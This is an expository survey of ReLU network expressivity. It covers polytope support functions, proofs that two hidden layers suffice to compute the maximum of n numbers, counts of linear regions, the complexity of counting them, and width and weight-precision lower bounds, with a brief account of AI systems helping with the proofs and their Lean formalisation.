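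A polytope is the convex hull of finitely many points, which means the smallest convex set that contains them. Its support function is

h_P(x) = the largest value of p·x over all points p in P.

The maximum always occurs at a corner, so h_P is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, one for each corner. Conversely, any maximum of finitely many linear functions is the support function of a polytope, namely the convex hull of the points whose coordinates are the coefficients of each function. Operations on these functions therefore correspond to operations on polytopes.

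| Function | Polytope |
|---|---|
| p·x | the single point p |
| max{a·x, b·x} | the line segment from a to b |
| h_P + h_Q | the Minkowski sum P + Q, made of all sums of a point of P and a point of Q |
| max{h_P, h_Q} | the convex hull of P and Q together |
| MAX_n | the simplex Δ with corners e₁, …, eₙ |

Here eᵢ is the point with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The simplex has dimension n − 1, so it is a triangle for n = 3 and a tetrahedron for n = 4. The tournament for four numbers corresponds to forming two opposite edges of the tetrahedron and then taking their convex hull.

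A zonotope is a Minkowski sum of line segments, such as a parallelogram, a cube or a regular hexagon. A bias-free network with one hidden layer computes a signed sum of neurons, and σ(w·x) is the support function of the segment from 0 to w. Grouping the terms by sign therefore writes the network as h_Q − h_P for two zonotopes P and Q, so it could compute MAX_n only if Δ + P = Q. Every zonotope has a centre of symmetry, but when Δ is a triangle, Δ + P has none and cannot equal Q. This is the geometric form of the arithmetic proof with f(x) − f(−x).

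In the second layer, a neuron receives a difference of two zonotopes' support functions, and

σ(h_Q − h_P) = max{h_Q, h_P} − h_P.

Two hidden layers therefore give signed sums of support functions of polytopes, where each polytope is the convex hull of the union of two zonotopes. The question becomes whether the support function of every simplex is such a sum.

The minus signs are essential. Bakaev and colleagues point to input-convex networks, which allow negative weights only on the original inputs. No fixed number of layers is enough for these networks to represent every convex piecewise linear function of four inputs.

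Minus signs also make it possible to cut a polytope into pieces. Take the segment from 0 to 2 and cut it at 1. Its two halves overlap in the point 1, and the support functions satisfy

max{0, 2x} = max{0, x} + max{x, 2x} − x.

The indicator function of a polytope is 1 on the polytope and 0 outside it. In general, if a weighted sum of indicator functions is 0 everywhere, then the sum of the support functions with the same weights is also 0. To see why, fix x and a number t, and keep only the points p of each polytope P with p·x ≥ t. Some points remain exactly when h_P(x) ≥ t. The Euler characteristic is additive and equals 1 for every nonempty polytope and 0 for the empty set, so applying it to the remaining parts shows that the weights of the polytopes with h_P(x) ≥ t add up to 0. Integrating over t gives the result for support functions.

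If two hidden layers can compute each piece of a polytope and each overlap between pieces, two hidden layers can also compute the whole polytope, so cutting it up adds no depth. Bakaev and colleagues found their formula for MAX₅ by cutting a tetrahedron into four pyramids with parallelogram bases. One pyramid has its apex at the midpoint of e₁ and e₂, and its base corners at e₁ and the midpoints of the edges e₁e₃, e₁e₄ and e₃e₄. Adding the fifth corner e₅ to this pyramid and doubling the size to avoid fractions gives the polytope of P₁. The other three pyramids give P₂, P₃ and P₄ in the same way, and the remaining five terms account for the overlaps.

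### The pieces of the general proof

Brunck and colleagues give two proofs that work for all n, and both build the simplex from a generalisation of these pyramids. A paramid is the convex hull of a point, its apex, and a parallelepiped, its base. Its support function has the form

max{c·x, max{a₁·x, b₁·x} + ⋯ + max{a_k·x, b_k·x}},

where c is the apex. Two hidden layers compute it, one for the maxima inside the sum and one for the outer maximum.

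Their combinatorial proof uses induction on n, assuming that two layers can compute MAX_{n−1}. Two layers can then also compute the support function of any polytope of dimension at most n − 2 because, by the Wang–Sun theorem, it is a signed sum of maxima of at most n − 1 linear functions. We can therefore leave these support functions out of the calculation until the end. I write f ≡ g when f and g differ only by a weighted sum of such support functions, which include linear functions, the support functions of single points. The aim is to show that h_Δ is equivalent in this sense to a signed sum of paramids.

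The first step is to enlarge the simplex n times and move its centre to the origin. The result is the set of all points y with

y₁ + ⋯ + yₙ = 0 and every yᵢ ≥ −1.

We cut it along the hyperplanes yᵢ = 0. Each piece P_A consists of the points with yᵢ ≥ 0 for i in a set A and yᵢ ≤ 0 for all other i.

For n = 3, the enlarged simplex is a triangle with corners (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), and the cuts are three lines through its centre that divide it into six pieces. The three pieces where two coordinates are positive are triangles. The one for A = {1, 2} has corners (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), so it is the original triangle Δ shifted by −e₃. The three pieces where only one coordinate is positive are parallelograms, each with twice the area of Δ. The one for A = {1} has corners (0, 0, 0), (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (2, −1, −1). Together, the six pieces fill the large triangle,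 whose area is nine times that of Δ.

Each parallelogram is a sum of two segments, which have dimension n − 2 = 1, so h_{P_A} ≡ 0. Each small triangle is a shifted copy of Δ, and shifting a polytope only adds a linear function to its support function, so h_{P_A} ≡ h_Δ.

The same two cases occur for every n. Brunck and colleagues show that P_A is the Minkowski sum of simplices, one for each index outside A, each with dimension |A|. If at least two indices are outside A, every summand has dimension at most n − 2 and h_{P_A} ≡ 0. If only one index is outside A, the only summand is a shifted copy of Δ.

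We could now recover h_Δ from the pieces P_A, but most of them aren't paramids. The main work is to replace a suitable weighted sum of all the P_A with paramids.

### Twelve triangles

Each paramid in the construction depends on three choices: an index v, an ordering π of the other n − 1 indices, and a set M of positions chosen from 2, 3, …, n − 1. There are n ways to choose v, (n − 1)! orderings and 2ⁿ⁻² sets, so the number of paramids is n! · 2ⁿ⁻². This is 12 for n = 3, 96 for n = 4 and 960 for n = 5.

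Write t = −y_v, and let uᵢ be the sum of the coordinates that come before position i in the ordering. The paramid K_{v,π,M} consists of the points y with coordinate sum 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 that satisfy one condition for each position i from 2 to n − 1:

- if i is in M, then 0 ≤ uᵢ ≤ t;
- if i is not in M, then the coordinate at position i is between −t and 0.

For a fixed t, these conditions confine n − 2 independent quantities to intervals of length t, so the slice is a parallelepiped whose edge lengths are proportional to t. As t goes from 1 to 0, the slices shrink from the base to the apex at the origin.

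With n = 3 there is only one position to decide about. For v = 3, the four paramids are triangles with one corner at the origin:

| Ordering | M | Other two corners | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | empty | (1, 0, −1) and (2, −1, −1) | + |
| 1, 2 | {2} | (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1) | − |
| 2, 1 | empty | (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 2, −1) | + |
| 2, 1 | {2} | (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1) | − |

The sign is + if M has an even number of members and − if it has an odd number. The four triangles cover one third of the large triangle, the part where y₃ is the smallest coordinate. This third splits into three parts, side by side. The outer two are each covered once with a plus sign, and the middle one, P_A for A = {1, 2}, is covered twice with a minus sign, so the signed counts are 1, −2 and 1.

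Doing the same for v = 1 and v = 2 fills the other two thirds. The two halves of each parallelogram come from different values of v, and both have count 1. Away from the boundaries, the signed sum of the 12 indicator functions is therefore 1 on the three parallelograms and −2 on the three small triangles.

In terms of support functions, the parallelograms contribute nothing and each small triangle contributes −2h_Δ, so the signed sum of the 12 paramids is ≡ −6h_Δ. Dividing by −6 expresses h_Δ in terms of paramids. This doesn't help for n = 3, since the paramids are themselves triangles and two layers can compute MAX₃ anyway. From n = 4 on, the paramids are simpler than the simplex in that two layers can compute every one of them.

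### The thermostat

For general n, the hard part is finding the signed number of paramids that contain a given point y. For a fixed v and ordering, the other coordinates of y, taken in that order, are the steps of a walk along a line. The walk starts at level 0 and, since the coordinates of y sum to 0, ends at level t = −y_v. The number uᵢ is the level just before step i. We can ignore points y whose walk hits 0 or t exactly along the way, since they only form boundaries, and we can assume t is between 0 and 1.

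Summing the signs over all sets M gives a product with one factor for each step from the second on:

(1 if the step is between −t and 0, otherwise 0) − (1 if the level before it is between 0 and t, otherwise 0).

The product is zero if any factor is zero. Below t, a downward step of size less than t gives 1 − 1 = 0. Above t, an upward step or a downward step of size more than t gives 0 − 0 = 0. A walk that falls below 0 can continue only with downward steps, so it never gets back up to t and its product is also zero. The remaining walks go up whenever they are below t and down whenever they are above it. Brunck and colleagues call them thermostat walks.

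Suppose y = (0.5, 0.6, −0.3, −0.8) and v = 4, so t = 0.8. The first three coordinates have six orderings. The walk with steps 0.5, 0.6, −0.3 passes through 0.5 and 1.1 and ends at 0.8, so it is a thermostat walk. The walk with steps 0.6, 0.5, −0.3 is also a thermostat walk. The ordering 0.5, −0.3, 0.6 fails because it steps down from 0.5, which is below 0.8, and the other three fail as well. Each of the two thermostat walks has one upward step after the first, which contributes a factor of −1, so the signed count is −2.

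In general, let s be the number of positive coordinates of y. An order for the s upward steps and an order for the n − 1 − s downward steps together determine a walk, because the thermostat rule fixes how the two lists merge. The next step is upward when the level is below t and downward when it is above. A step in the required direction is always available, because the remaining steps add up to the distance left to t. There are therefore s!(n − 1 − s)! walks, each with sign (−1)ˢ⁻¹.

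Thermostat walks exist only if every downward step is smaller than t, so y_v must be the smallest coordinate of y. Exactly one choice of v satisfies this. The total over all v therefore depends only on how many coordinates of y are positive, and it is constant on each piece P_A. With |A| for the number of members of A, the identity is

sum of ±(indicator of K_{v,π,M}) = sum over A of (−1)^(|A|−1) |A|!(n − |A| − 1)! · (indicator of P_A),

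except at boundary points. For n = 3, the coefficients are 1 when |A| = 1 and −2 when |A| = 2, as in the example.

The boundary points do no harm, since polytopes of lower dimension can correct the identity there, and their support functions are among the terms we are leaving out. The rule for indicator functions now turns the identity into one for support functions. Only the n pieces with |A| = n − 1 survive on the right, each with coefficient (−1)ⁿ(n − 1)! and each ≡ h_Δ. Hence

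h_Δ ≡ ((−1)ⁿ/n!) · (sum of ±h_K over all n! · 2ⁿ⁻² paramids K).

We still have to add back the terms we left out, which come from the boundaries and from the pieces with |A| ≤ n − 2. By the induction hypothesis, two layers can compute all of them. We run all the networks in parallel, and the output layer adds their results with the right weights. So two layers can compute MAX_n, and by the Wang–Sun theorem they can compute every CPWL function. The weights for MAX_n are all rational.

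Brunck and colleagues also show directly that the convex hull of any two zonotopes is a signed sum of paramids, up to terms of lower dimension. Considering only paramids therefore loses none of the power of two layers.

### A proof by filling boundaries

The other proof by Brunck and colleagues uses homological algebra, which studies, among other things, when a closed surface is the boundary of something. It also ignores polytopes of lower dimension, so a polytope is determined by its facets (its faces of one dimension less). To build a simplex from paramids, it is therefore enough to build something with the same boundary.

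By induction, we can build each facet of the simplex from paramids, and the copies on neighbouring facets fit together without leaving free edges. Each of these paramids has its apex at the origin, so its base, a parallelepiped, determines it, and we can work with the bases alone. We need to show that a closed arrangement of k-dimensional parallelepipeds is the boundary of an arrangement one dimension higher. This holds exactly when the parallelepipeds cancel after we ignore their positions and keep only their edge directions and orientations.

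The arrangement from the induction step need not satisfy this condition, but a doubling trick fixes this. We enlarge the arrangement by a factor of 2 and cut each parallelepiped into 2ᵏ copies of the original. If we ignore positions, the new arrangement counts as 2ᵏ times the old one. The paramids over it, however, are the old paramids at twice the size, and cutting them up changes nothing, so they count as 2 times the old ones. We then subtract the new arrangement from 2ᵏ copies of the old one. The parallelepipeds cancel, so the difference can be filled, while its paramids add up to 2ᵏ − 2 times the boundary we want. Since k is at least 2, this number is not zero, and dividing by it completes the step.

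### Other proofs and the part played by AI

Brunck and colleagues name two concurrent proofs, one by Zimmermann and one by Tallavarjula and Rastegar. Myrisiotis (2026) reports in *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* that Tallavarjula and Rastegar's proof gives an explicit network for MAX_n without biases, with integer weights in the hidden layers and fractions only in the output layer.

Zimmermann's *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* simplifies the construction for the maximum and credits the proof by Brunck and colleagues as its inspiration. It describes each pyramid by a caterpillar tree, which is a path with extra leaves attached. One input is the apex, and the others are the vertices of the tree. For each edge of the tree, a first-layer neuron computes σ(parent − child), and a second-layer neuron adds these values to the difference between the last input on the path and the apex. A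 signed average over all such trees agrees with MAX_n up to terms of lower dimension. Support functions of the pyramids' faces correct for these terms, so the construction does not need networks for smaller maxima.

AI systems contributed to several of these results. Rueß and colleagues asked language models to find patterns in their computed solutions, but nothing from this entered their paper. The AI contributions came a few months later. For the combinatorial proof, Brunck and colleagues supplied the plan of cutting the simplex into pyramids and handling the overlaps by induction. Claude Opus 5.5 did the calculations in small dimensions, recognised the patterns in the results and proposed the constructions behind the thermostat count. For the homological proof, humans devised the strategy, and ChatGPT models contributed the doubling map and proved the criterion for filling an arrangement.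 Zimmermann obtained his results by using Claude Code and Codex to search for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, also translated the combinatorial proof for MAX_n into Lean from a draft of the paper, with very little human help. Brunck and colleagues checked that the Lean definitions and theorem statement express what was intended, and Lean verified the proof.

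## How many linear pieces does a network have?

A network with n inputs and one hidden layer of w neurons has at most about wⁿ/n! linear pieces when w is much larger than n. Each further hidden layer can multiply this number, so the maximum grows exponentially with depth. Networks with random or trained weights usually have far fewer pieces than the maximum.

Papers define a linear piece in different ways, and the definitions can give different counts. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) lists six. In one of its examples, a network with six neurons computes max{−x₂, min{0, −x₁}}. This network has seven activation patterns, two of which occur only on half-lines. The other five fill regions of the plane, which merge into three linear pieces. A network never has more linear pieces than activation patterns,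 so any upper bound on patterns also holds for pieces.

### Cutting space with hyperplanes

Unless some of the bends cancel, the linear pieces of a network with one hidden layer are the regions between its neurons' hyperplanes.

With two inputs, the hyperplanes are lines. Suppose we draw four lines, no two parallel and no three through the same point. Each new line crosses all the earlier ones. For instance, three crossings divide the fourth line into four stretches, and each stretch splits one region in two. The four lines therefore add 1, 2, 3 and 4 regions to the undivided plane, for a total of 11.

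The same argument works in n dimensions. Let Z(w, n) be the largest number of regions that w hyperplanes can make. The other w − 1 hyperplanes cut the last one into at most Z(w − 1, n − 1) parts, and each part splits one region, so

Z(w, n) = Z(w − 1, n) + Z(w − 1, n − 1).

The solution is a formula that Zaslavsky published in 1975:

Z(w, n) = C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + ⋯ + C(w, n),

where C(w, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of w. For four lines in the plane this is 1 + 4 + 6 = 11. If w is at most n, the sum equals 2ʷ, because every combination of on and off occurs somewhere.

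*On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) used this count as the baseline for shallow networks and showed that deep networks with the same number of neurons can have many more pieces, at least in the limit of large networks.

### Folding an interval

Composing the tent function g with itself shows how depth multiplies pieces. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, g(x) goes from 0 to 1, so g(g(x)) rises to 1 and falls back to 0. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, g(x) returns from 1 to 0, and g(g(x)) rises and falls again. The graph of g(g(x)) is therefore two narrow tents side by side, with four pieces on the interval from 0 to 1. Each further composition doubles the number of tents, so composing k copies of g gives a sawtooth with 2ᵏ pieces, whose slopes alternate between 2ᵏ and −2ᵏ.

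A network with k hidden layers of three neurons computes this sawtooth, since the affine map between two layers can include the output weights of each tent. A network with one hidden layer needs a neuron for each of the 2ᵏ − 1 breakpoints to compute the same function on the same interval. For k = 10, the deep network has 30 neurons and the shallow one needs 1,023. Telgarsky's argument for depth relies on the fact that composing layers can multiply the number of pieces, while more neurons in the same layer only add breakpoints.

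The tents don't even achieve the maximum. On any piece that the earlier layers have produced, each neuron in the next layer receives an affine function of x, which crosses zero at most once. A layer of width w therefore cuts each piece into at most w + 1 parts. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a network with one input can reach this limit in every layer at once, provided that each layer has at least three neurons. The maximum is then

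(w₁ + 1)(w₂ + 1)⋯(wₖ + 1),

where w₁, …, wₖ are the widths. Ten layers of three neurons can produce 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 pieces, while 30 neurons in one layer produce at most 31.

### Folding with several inputs

The map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (|x₁|, |x₂|) folds the plane into one quadrant, like a sheet of paper folded twice. If a later layer bends the function along a line in that quadrant, the bend appears in all four quadrants of the original plane.

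Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, turned this picture into a general lower bound. They divide each layer except the last into n groups, one for each input coordinate. A group of p neurons folds its coordinate p times onto the interval from 0 to 1, so the layer maps pⁿ separate cubes onto a single cube. The next layer folds that cube again, and the last layer cuts it with hyperplanes. If every width is at least n, the maximum number of pieces is at least

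⌊w₁/n⌋ⁿ ⋯ ⌊wₖ₋₁/n⌋ⁿ · Z(wₖ, n),

where ⌊·⌋ means rounding down. Serra and colleagues improved the folding so that each ⌊wᵢ/n⌋ becomes ⌊wᵢ/n⌋ + 1, for widths of at least 3n.

Their upper bound applies Zaslavsky's formula layer by layer. Within a region where the earlier layers are affine, the neurons of the next layer switch along hyperplanes, so they cut the region into at most Z(w, n) parts. In a region where only r neurons of some earlier layer are on, the output of that layer varies in at most r dimensions, and later layers can make fewer cuts. To allow for this, Serra and colleagues add up the products

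C(w₁, j₁) · C(w₂, j₂) ⋯ C(wₖ, jₖ)

over all whole numbers j₁, …, jₖ such that each jₗ is at most n, at most wₗ, and at most wᵢ − jᵢ for every earlier layer i. If all the widths are at least 2n, the last condition has no effect and the bound is simply Z(w₁, n)⋯Z(wₖ, n).

With two inputs and three layers of width 6, the numbers are as follows.

| Quantity | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Maximum for one hidden layer of 18 neurons | 172 |
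| Lower bound of Montúfar and colleagues for three layers of 6 | 1,782 |
| Lower bound of Serra and colleagues for three layers of 6 | 5,632 |
| Upper bound of Serra and colleagues for three layers of 6 | 10,648 |

For a network with n inputs and k layers of equal width w, the lower and upper bounds both grow like wⁿᵏ when n and k are fixed. As w grows, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound approaches (nⁿ/n!)ᵏ⁻¹. With three layers, this limit is 4 for two inputs but about 7.6 million for ten, so the bounds are close only when there are few inputs.

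Depth does not increase the maximum number of pieces when the number of inputs, n, is at least the total number of neurons. A single layer can then realise every activation pattern, and Serra and colleagues proved that splitting the same neurons equally among several layers always lowers the maximum. With four inputs, one layer of four neurons can have 16 pieces, while two layers of two have at most 11. Narrow early layers lower the maximum most. If the first layer has only one neuron, for example, all later bends are parallel.

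### Typical networks

The large counts depend on each layer's outputs crossing the breakpoints of the next layer. If we halve the output of each tent in the ten-layer sawtooth, every layer computes h = g/2. Then h(x) = x for x between 0 and 1/2, and h(x) = 1 − x for x between 1/2 and 1. These outputs all lie between 0 and 1/2, where h leaves its input unchanged, so h(h(x)) = h(x). The layers after the first therefore add no pieces, and the network has two pieces on the interval instead of 1,024.

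Montúfar and colleagues point out that small enough changes to the weights cannot destroy a piece. Networks with very many pieces therefore occupy a positive volume of parameter space, but this volume can be tiny.

In 2019 Hanin and Rolnick bounded the average number of pieces over random weights and biases. As summarised in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025), under reasonable conditions on the distribution, the average is at most of the order of the number of neurons raised to the power n, the number of inputs, regardless of depth. For a network with one input and ten layers of three neurons, this means something like 30 pieces, compared with a maximum of over a million.

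A calculation with one input shows why depth matters so little here. Let z(x) be the weighted sum that a neuron receives before its bias, and let b be minus the bias, so that the neuron switches where z(x) = b. Suppose b is random, independent of the earlier layers, with probability density ρ. Over a short stretch of length dx, z passes through |z′(x)|dx values, and the chance that b is among them is

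ρ(z(x)) · |z′(x)| dx.

Integrating this over an interval gives the expected number of times the neuron switches there. If ρ is bounded and the slopes do not grow from layer to layer, a neuron in the tenth layer switches about as often as one in the first, so the number of breakpoints is roughly proportional to the number of neurons. In the sawtooth, by contrast, the slope doubles with every layer.

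Training does not seem to bring networks close to the maximum either. Stargalla and colleagues cite Hanin and Rolnick as evidence that networks trained by gradient descent have fewer pieces. Gaines and Bi (2026) report similar evidence in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*. They trained small networks to tell apart synthetic clusters of points and counted the exact number of activation regions over the whole input space. The table shows their averages for networks with four inputs and layers of width 16, next to values from the formulas above.

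| Hidden layers | Regions after training | Maximum for one layer with as many neurons | Upper bound of Serra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 2,517 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 223,000 | 213,053 | 16 billion |
| 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 40 trillion |

The deep networks had about as many regions as a single wide layer with the same number of neurons can have. With four layers, the upper bound is more than 60 million times the actual count.

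### What the count leaves out

When a network has many pieces, they cannot always be set independently. The ten-layer network for the sawtooth has 118 parameters, far too few to choose 1,024 slopes independently. A network with one hidden layer of 1,023 neurons has 3,070 parameters, and each of its breakpoints can be placed anywhere. Montúfar and colleagues describe the functions computed by deep networks like the first as complicated but rigid, because the same computation repeats in many places.

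The number of pieces also doesn't reflect how large the bends are. Adding one millionth of the sawtooth to a constant function changes the output by at most a millionth, but increases the number of pieces on the interval from 1 to 1,024. A small count is more informative, because a function of one input with p pieces can switch between rising and falling at most p − 1 times.

Serra and colleagues looked for a link between the number of linear pieces and accuracy in networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Each network had a total of 22 neurons, divided between two hidden layers in various ways. Among networks with at least four neurons in each layer, those with more pieces tended to have lower error. Networks with a very narrow layer could have many pieces and still perform badly.

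### Pieces near the data

Patel and Montúfar measure how densely the pieces lie around the data, rather than their total number. They add random noise to the biases of a given network and calculate how much of the breakpoint set falls, on average, inside a small ball around an input. They then divide by the ball's volume and average over the data to get the local complexity. For a network with one-dimensional input, this is the expected number of breakpoints per unit length near the data.

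Their formula for it is approximately the average of ρ(z(x)) · |z′(x)|, summed over all neurons. This is the same product as in the calculation for random networks. With several input variables, the length of the gradient replaces |z′(x)|. A neuron contributes only at inputs x where a path of active neurons connects it to the output.

Unlike the total count, this density, the local complexity, is provably connected to how steep the function is. Patel and Montúfar show that when the local complexity is low, the average slope near the data must also be small, up to constants and small correction terms. They also bound the local complexity in terms of the size of the weights. In an experiment with 1,000 MNIST images and a network with layers of 200 neurons, the local complexity and the average slope both fell late in training, as the network became harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen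 changes to the images. The constants in the theorem can change during training, so the theorem may not fully explain the drop in slope.

The total number of pieces can behave differently from the local complexity. Wei, Qi and colleagues (*AffineLens*, 2026) trained networks to separate two crescents of points and counted the pieces inside the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. In one network, the number rose from 3,796 after 100 passes through the data to 7,026 after 5,000. A count over the whole square includes bends far from any data point, which have little effect on the local complexity.

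### Neighbours and distances

Two activation regions are neighbours if they share a wall. Four lines in general position have 16 walls between their 11 regions, because the other three lines cut each line into four stretches. Every wall borders two regions, so a region has 32/11 ≈ 2.9 neighbours on average. With more lines the average rises towards 4 but never reaches it.

Gaines and Bi proved that, for n inputs, regions have at most 2n neighbours on average, whatever the depth and width, for all weights outside a set of volume zero. The proof removes one neuron at a time and counts the regions and walls that disappear, much like the recursion for Z(w, n). In their experiments, regions containing training data had more neighbours than average.

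They also bounded the diameter, which is the number of walls we must cross to get between the two regions that are furthest apart. It is at most (m + 1)ᵏ, where m is the largest width and k is the number of hidden layers. The bound does not depend on the number of inputs, because we can take a straight path between the regions. Along a line, the network is a function of one input, so the path meets at most (m + 1)ᵏ regions.

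Trained networks had diameters much smaller than this bound. For four layers of width 16, the bound is 83,521, but the estimated diameter was about 76 with four inputs. With five inputs it was about 71, even though the average number of regions rose from 624,000 to 5.03 million.

### Counting the pieces of a given network

We can easily check whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one piece by grouping the neurons that bend along the same hyperplane and testing whether the bends in each group cancel. Counting the pieces exactly is much harder. Stargalla and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Computer scientists widely believe that no algorithm can count the pieces in polynomial time.

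With two hidden layers, even the question of whether there is more than one piece is NP-complete, so a fast general method would also decide whether any given logical formula has a solution. The proof converts a formula into a network. Let the formula have n variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and let it require several clauses to hold, such as "x₁ or not x₂". The first hidden layer computes two kinds of terms:

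- a penalty for each clause, which for this example is σ(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂)). It is 1 if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which breaks the clause, and 0 for the other three combinations of truth values;
- the distance from each coordinate to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

The second hidden layer has one neuron, which subtracts all the penalties and distances from 1/(n + 1) and applies σ. At a solution of the formula, the penalties and distances are all 0, so the output is 1/(n + 1). If the formula has no solution, they add up to at least 1/(n + 1) everywhere, so the output is always 0 and the network has a single piece.

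For networks with three or more hidden layers, even approximating the number of pieces to within any factor smaller than 2ⁿ + 1 is NP-hard. Stargalla and colleagues show this by building networks that have one piece if the formula has no solution and at least 2ⁿ + 1 pieces if it has one.

These results concern the worst case, but programs can count the pieces of small networks exactly. Gaines and Bi start from one activation region and test, for each neuron, whether switching its state leads to a neighbouring region. Each test is a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints that computers solve quickly. They repeat this for every new region until none are left. AffineLens, by Wei and colleagues, also uses linear programs, but it subdivides a bounded box one layer at a time. It found 2,149,855 pieces for one layer of 64 neurons with five inputs, about a quarter of the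 maximum of 8,303,633 that Zaslavsky's formula gives for the whole space. For four layers of 32 neurons with four inputs, it found 2,294,901.

It is feasible to count the linear pieces of a network with many inputs if it has few neurons. Serra and colleagues could do this for MNIST networks with 784 inputs because their 22 neurons have at most 2²², or about 4.2 million, activation patterns. Counting soon takes too long as the number of neurons grows. Gaines and Bi tried it on a network with eight inputs and 128 neurons, trained on Californian house prices, and stopped after 8 million regions without having found them all.

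## What does a network with few layers pay in width and in weight precision?

Two hidden layers can compute every CPWL function, but they may have to be very wide, and their weights may have to be exact fractions with large denominators. Both problems already appear for MAX_N. The knockout tournament finds the largest of ten numbers with 31 neurons in four hidden layers. For the same ten numbers, the Caterpillar Net, the general two-layer construction in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, has more than a trillion neurons in its second layer.

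### The Caterpillar Net

For N ≥ 3, the widths of the Caterpillar Net's two hidden layers are

h₁ = C(N, 2) + N + 1 and h₂ = 3ᴺ⁻² · C_N − N(N − 1) + 2.

Here C_N is the sum, over m from 2 to N − 1, of

C(N, m) · (m!/2) · (N − m) · m^(N−m−1).

The first layer has a neuron σ(xᵢ − xⱼ) for each pair of inputs and N + 1 more neurons that let the second layer recover the inputs. C_N is the number of caterpillar trees used in the construction. To build one, we choose m inputs for the path and put them in order, counting an order and its reverse as the same. We then pick the apex from the other N − m inputs and attach each remaining input to one of the m path vertices.

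The factor 3ᴺ⁻² comes from the corrections in lower dimensions. Each tree has N − 2 edges, and each edge can be absent from a correction term, appear as a linear term or appear inside a ReLU. At least N(N − 1) of the resulting functions are ReLUs of a single difference xᵢ − xⱼ, which the first layer already computes. The last two neurons pass these and any other leftover terms to the output.

| N | Widths of the Caterpillar Net | Widths of the tournament |
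|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7, 5 | 5, 3 |
| 4 | 11, 314 | 6, 3 |
| 5 | 16, 9,702 | 8, 5, 3 |
| 10 | 56, about 1.25 trillion | 15, 8, 5, 3 |

The formula is an upper bound. For six numbers it gives a second layer of 315,872 neurons, compared with 41 in Myrisiotis's network. As N grows, h₁ is about N²/2 and h₂ is at most 2^(O(N log N)). The bound on h₂ improves on the recursive construction of Brunck and colleagues, for which *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* gives a second-layer width of 2^(Θ(N²)). The proof defines the output weights only through an average over so many linear systems that nobody can compute it for large N.

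### Cliques and a lower bound on width

Some of this width is unavoidable. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proved that a network with L hidden layers that computes MAX_d has width at least

0.1 · d^(1 + 1/(2^(L−1) − 1))

for L from 2 up to log₂ log₂ d − 1. The exponent is 2 for two hidden layers, 4/3 for three and 8/7 for four. The bound holds for arbitrary real weights, even if the network equals the maximum only when all inputs lie between 0 and 1.

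For two hidden layers, he proved a slightly stronger bound of about d²/8. With 65,536 inputs, the width must therefore be at least 537 million, compared with about 264,000 under the bound for three layers. The tournament has 16 layers for this many inputs, and its widest layer has 98,304 neurons.

The proof for two hidden layers shows that a narrow first layer can be made useless. We first remove the biases, which at most doubles the width. We then draw a graph with one point for each input and a line between every two points. For each first-layer neuron that uses at least two inputs, we erase the line between the first two inputs it uses.

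A clique is a set of points that are all joined to each other. By Turán's theorem, a graph on d points with more than (1 − 1/(r − 1)) · d²/2 lines contains a clique of r points. For r = 3, this means that more than d²/4 lines force a triangle. The full graph has d(d − 1)/2 lines, so a bias-free first layer with fewer than about d²/4 neurons leaves a triangle.

Suppose the triangle consists of inputs 1, 2 and 3. Any neuron that uses at least two inputs must use one outside the triangle, since otherwise it would erase one of the triangle's lines. We fix the outside inputs at negative values, each far larger in size than the one before, so that the last outside input each such neuron uses outweighs its other inputs and determines whether it is on. A neuron that uses only one input also has a fixed state, because x₁, x₂ and x₃ stay between 0 and 1 and so never change sign.

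No first-layer neuron switches while x₁, x₂ and x₃ vary in this range, so the first layer is affine there and we can merge it into the second. This gives a network with one hidden layer that computes the largest of three numbers, which is impossible. The bias-free network must therefore have width at least about d²/4, and the original network at least half that.

The same argument extends to more layers by removing one layer at a time and using larger cliques. If a network has three hidden layers of width about d^(4/3), the graph keeps a clique of about d^(2/3) inputs. The two remaining layers must compute the maximum of these inputs, which takes a width of about (d^(2/3))² = d^(4/3).

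*Two Hidden Layers Suffice* reports that Lu (2026) proved a sharper bound for two-layer networks, whose first layer needs at least C(N, 2) − ⌊4N/3⌋ neurons for N ≥ 4. For 100 numbers the bound is 4,817, and the Caterpillar Net has 5,051, which leaves little room for improvement. No known lower bound for the second layer grows with N, so a second layer of modest width could still be enough.

A network with few layers needs much less width to approximate MAX_d than the known constructions use to compute it exactly. Safran cites an earlier result of his with Reichman and Valiant that two hidden layers of width about d² can approximate MAX_d to any accuracy in mean squared error, for inputs from a continuous distribution. The weights grow as the error shrinks, but the width stays the same.

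### Integer and decimal weights

Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved in 2023 that networks with integer weights need at least ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers to compute MAX_n. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert extended their method to fractions in *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks with Bounded Depth*. If every weight is an integer divided by a power of N, and p is a prime that does not divide N, then computing MAX_n requires at least ⌈log_p n⌉ hidden layers.

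For decimal fractions, N is 10 and the best choice is p = 3. The same choice works for binary fractions, which computers usually use to store weights. Since ⌈log₃ 10⌉ = 3, no two-layer network with ordinary floating-point weights exactly equals MAX₁₀.

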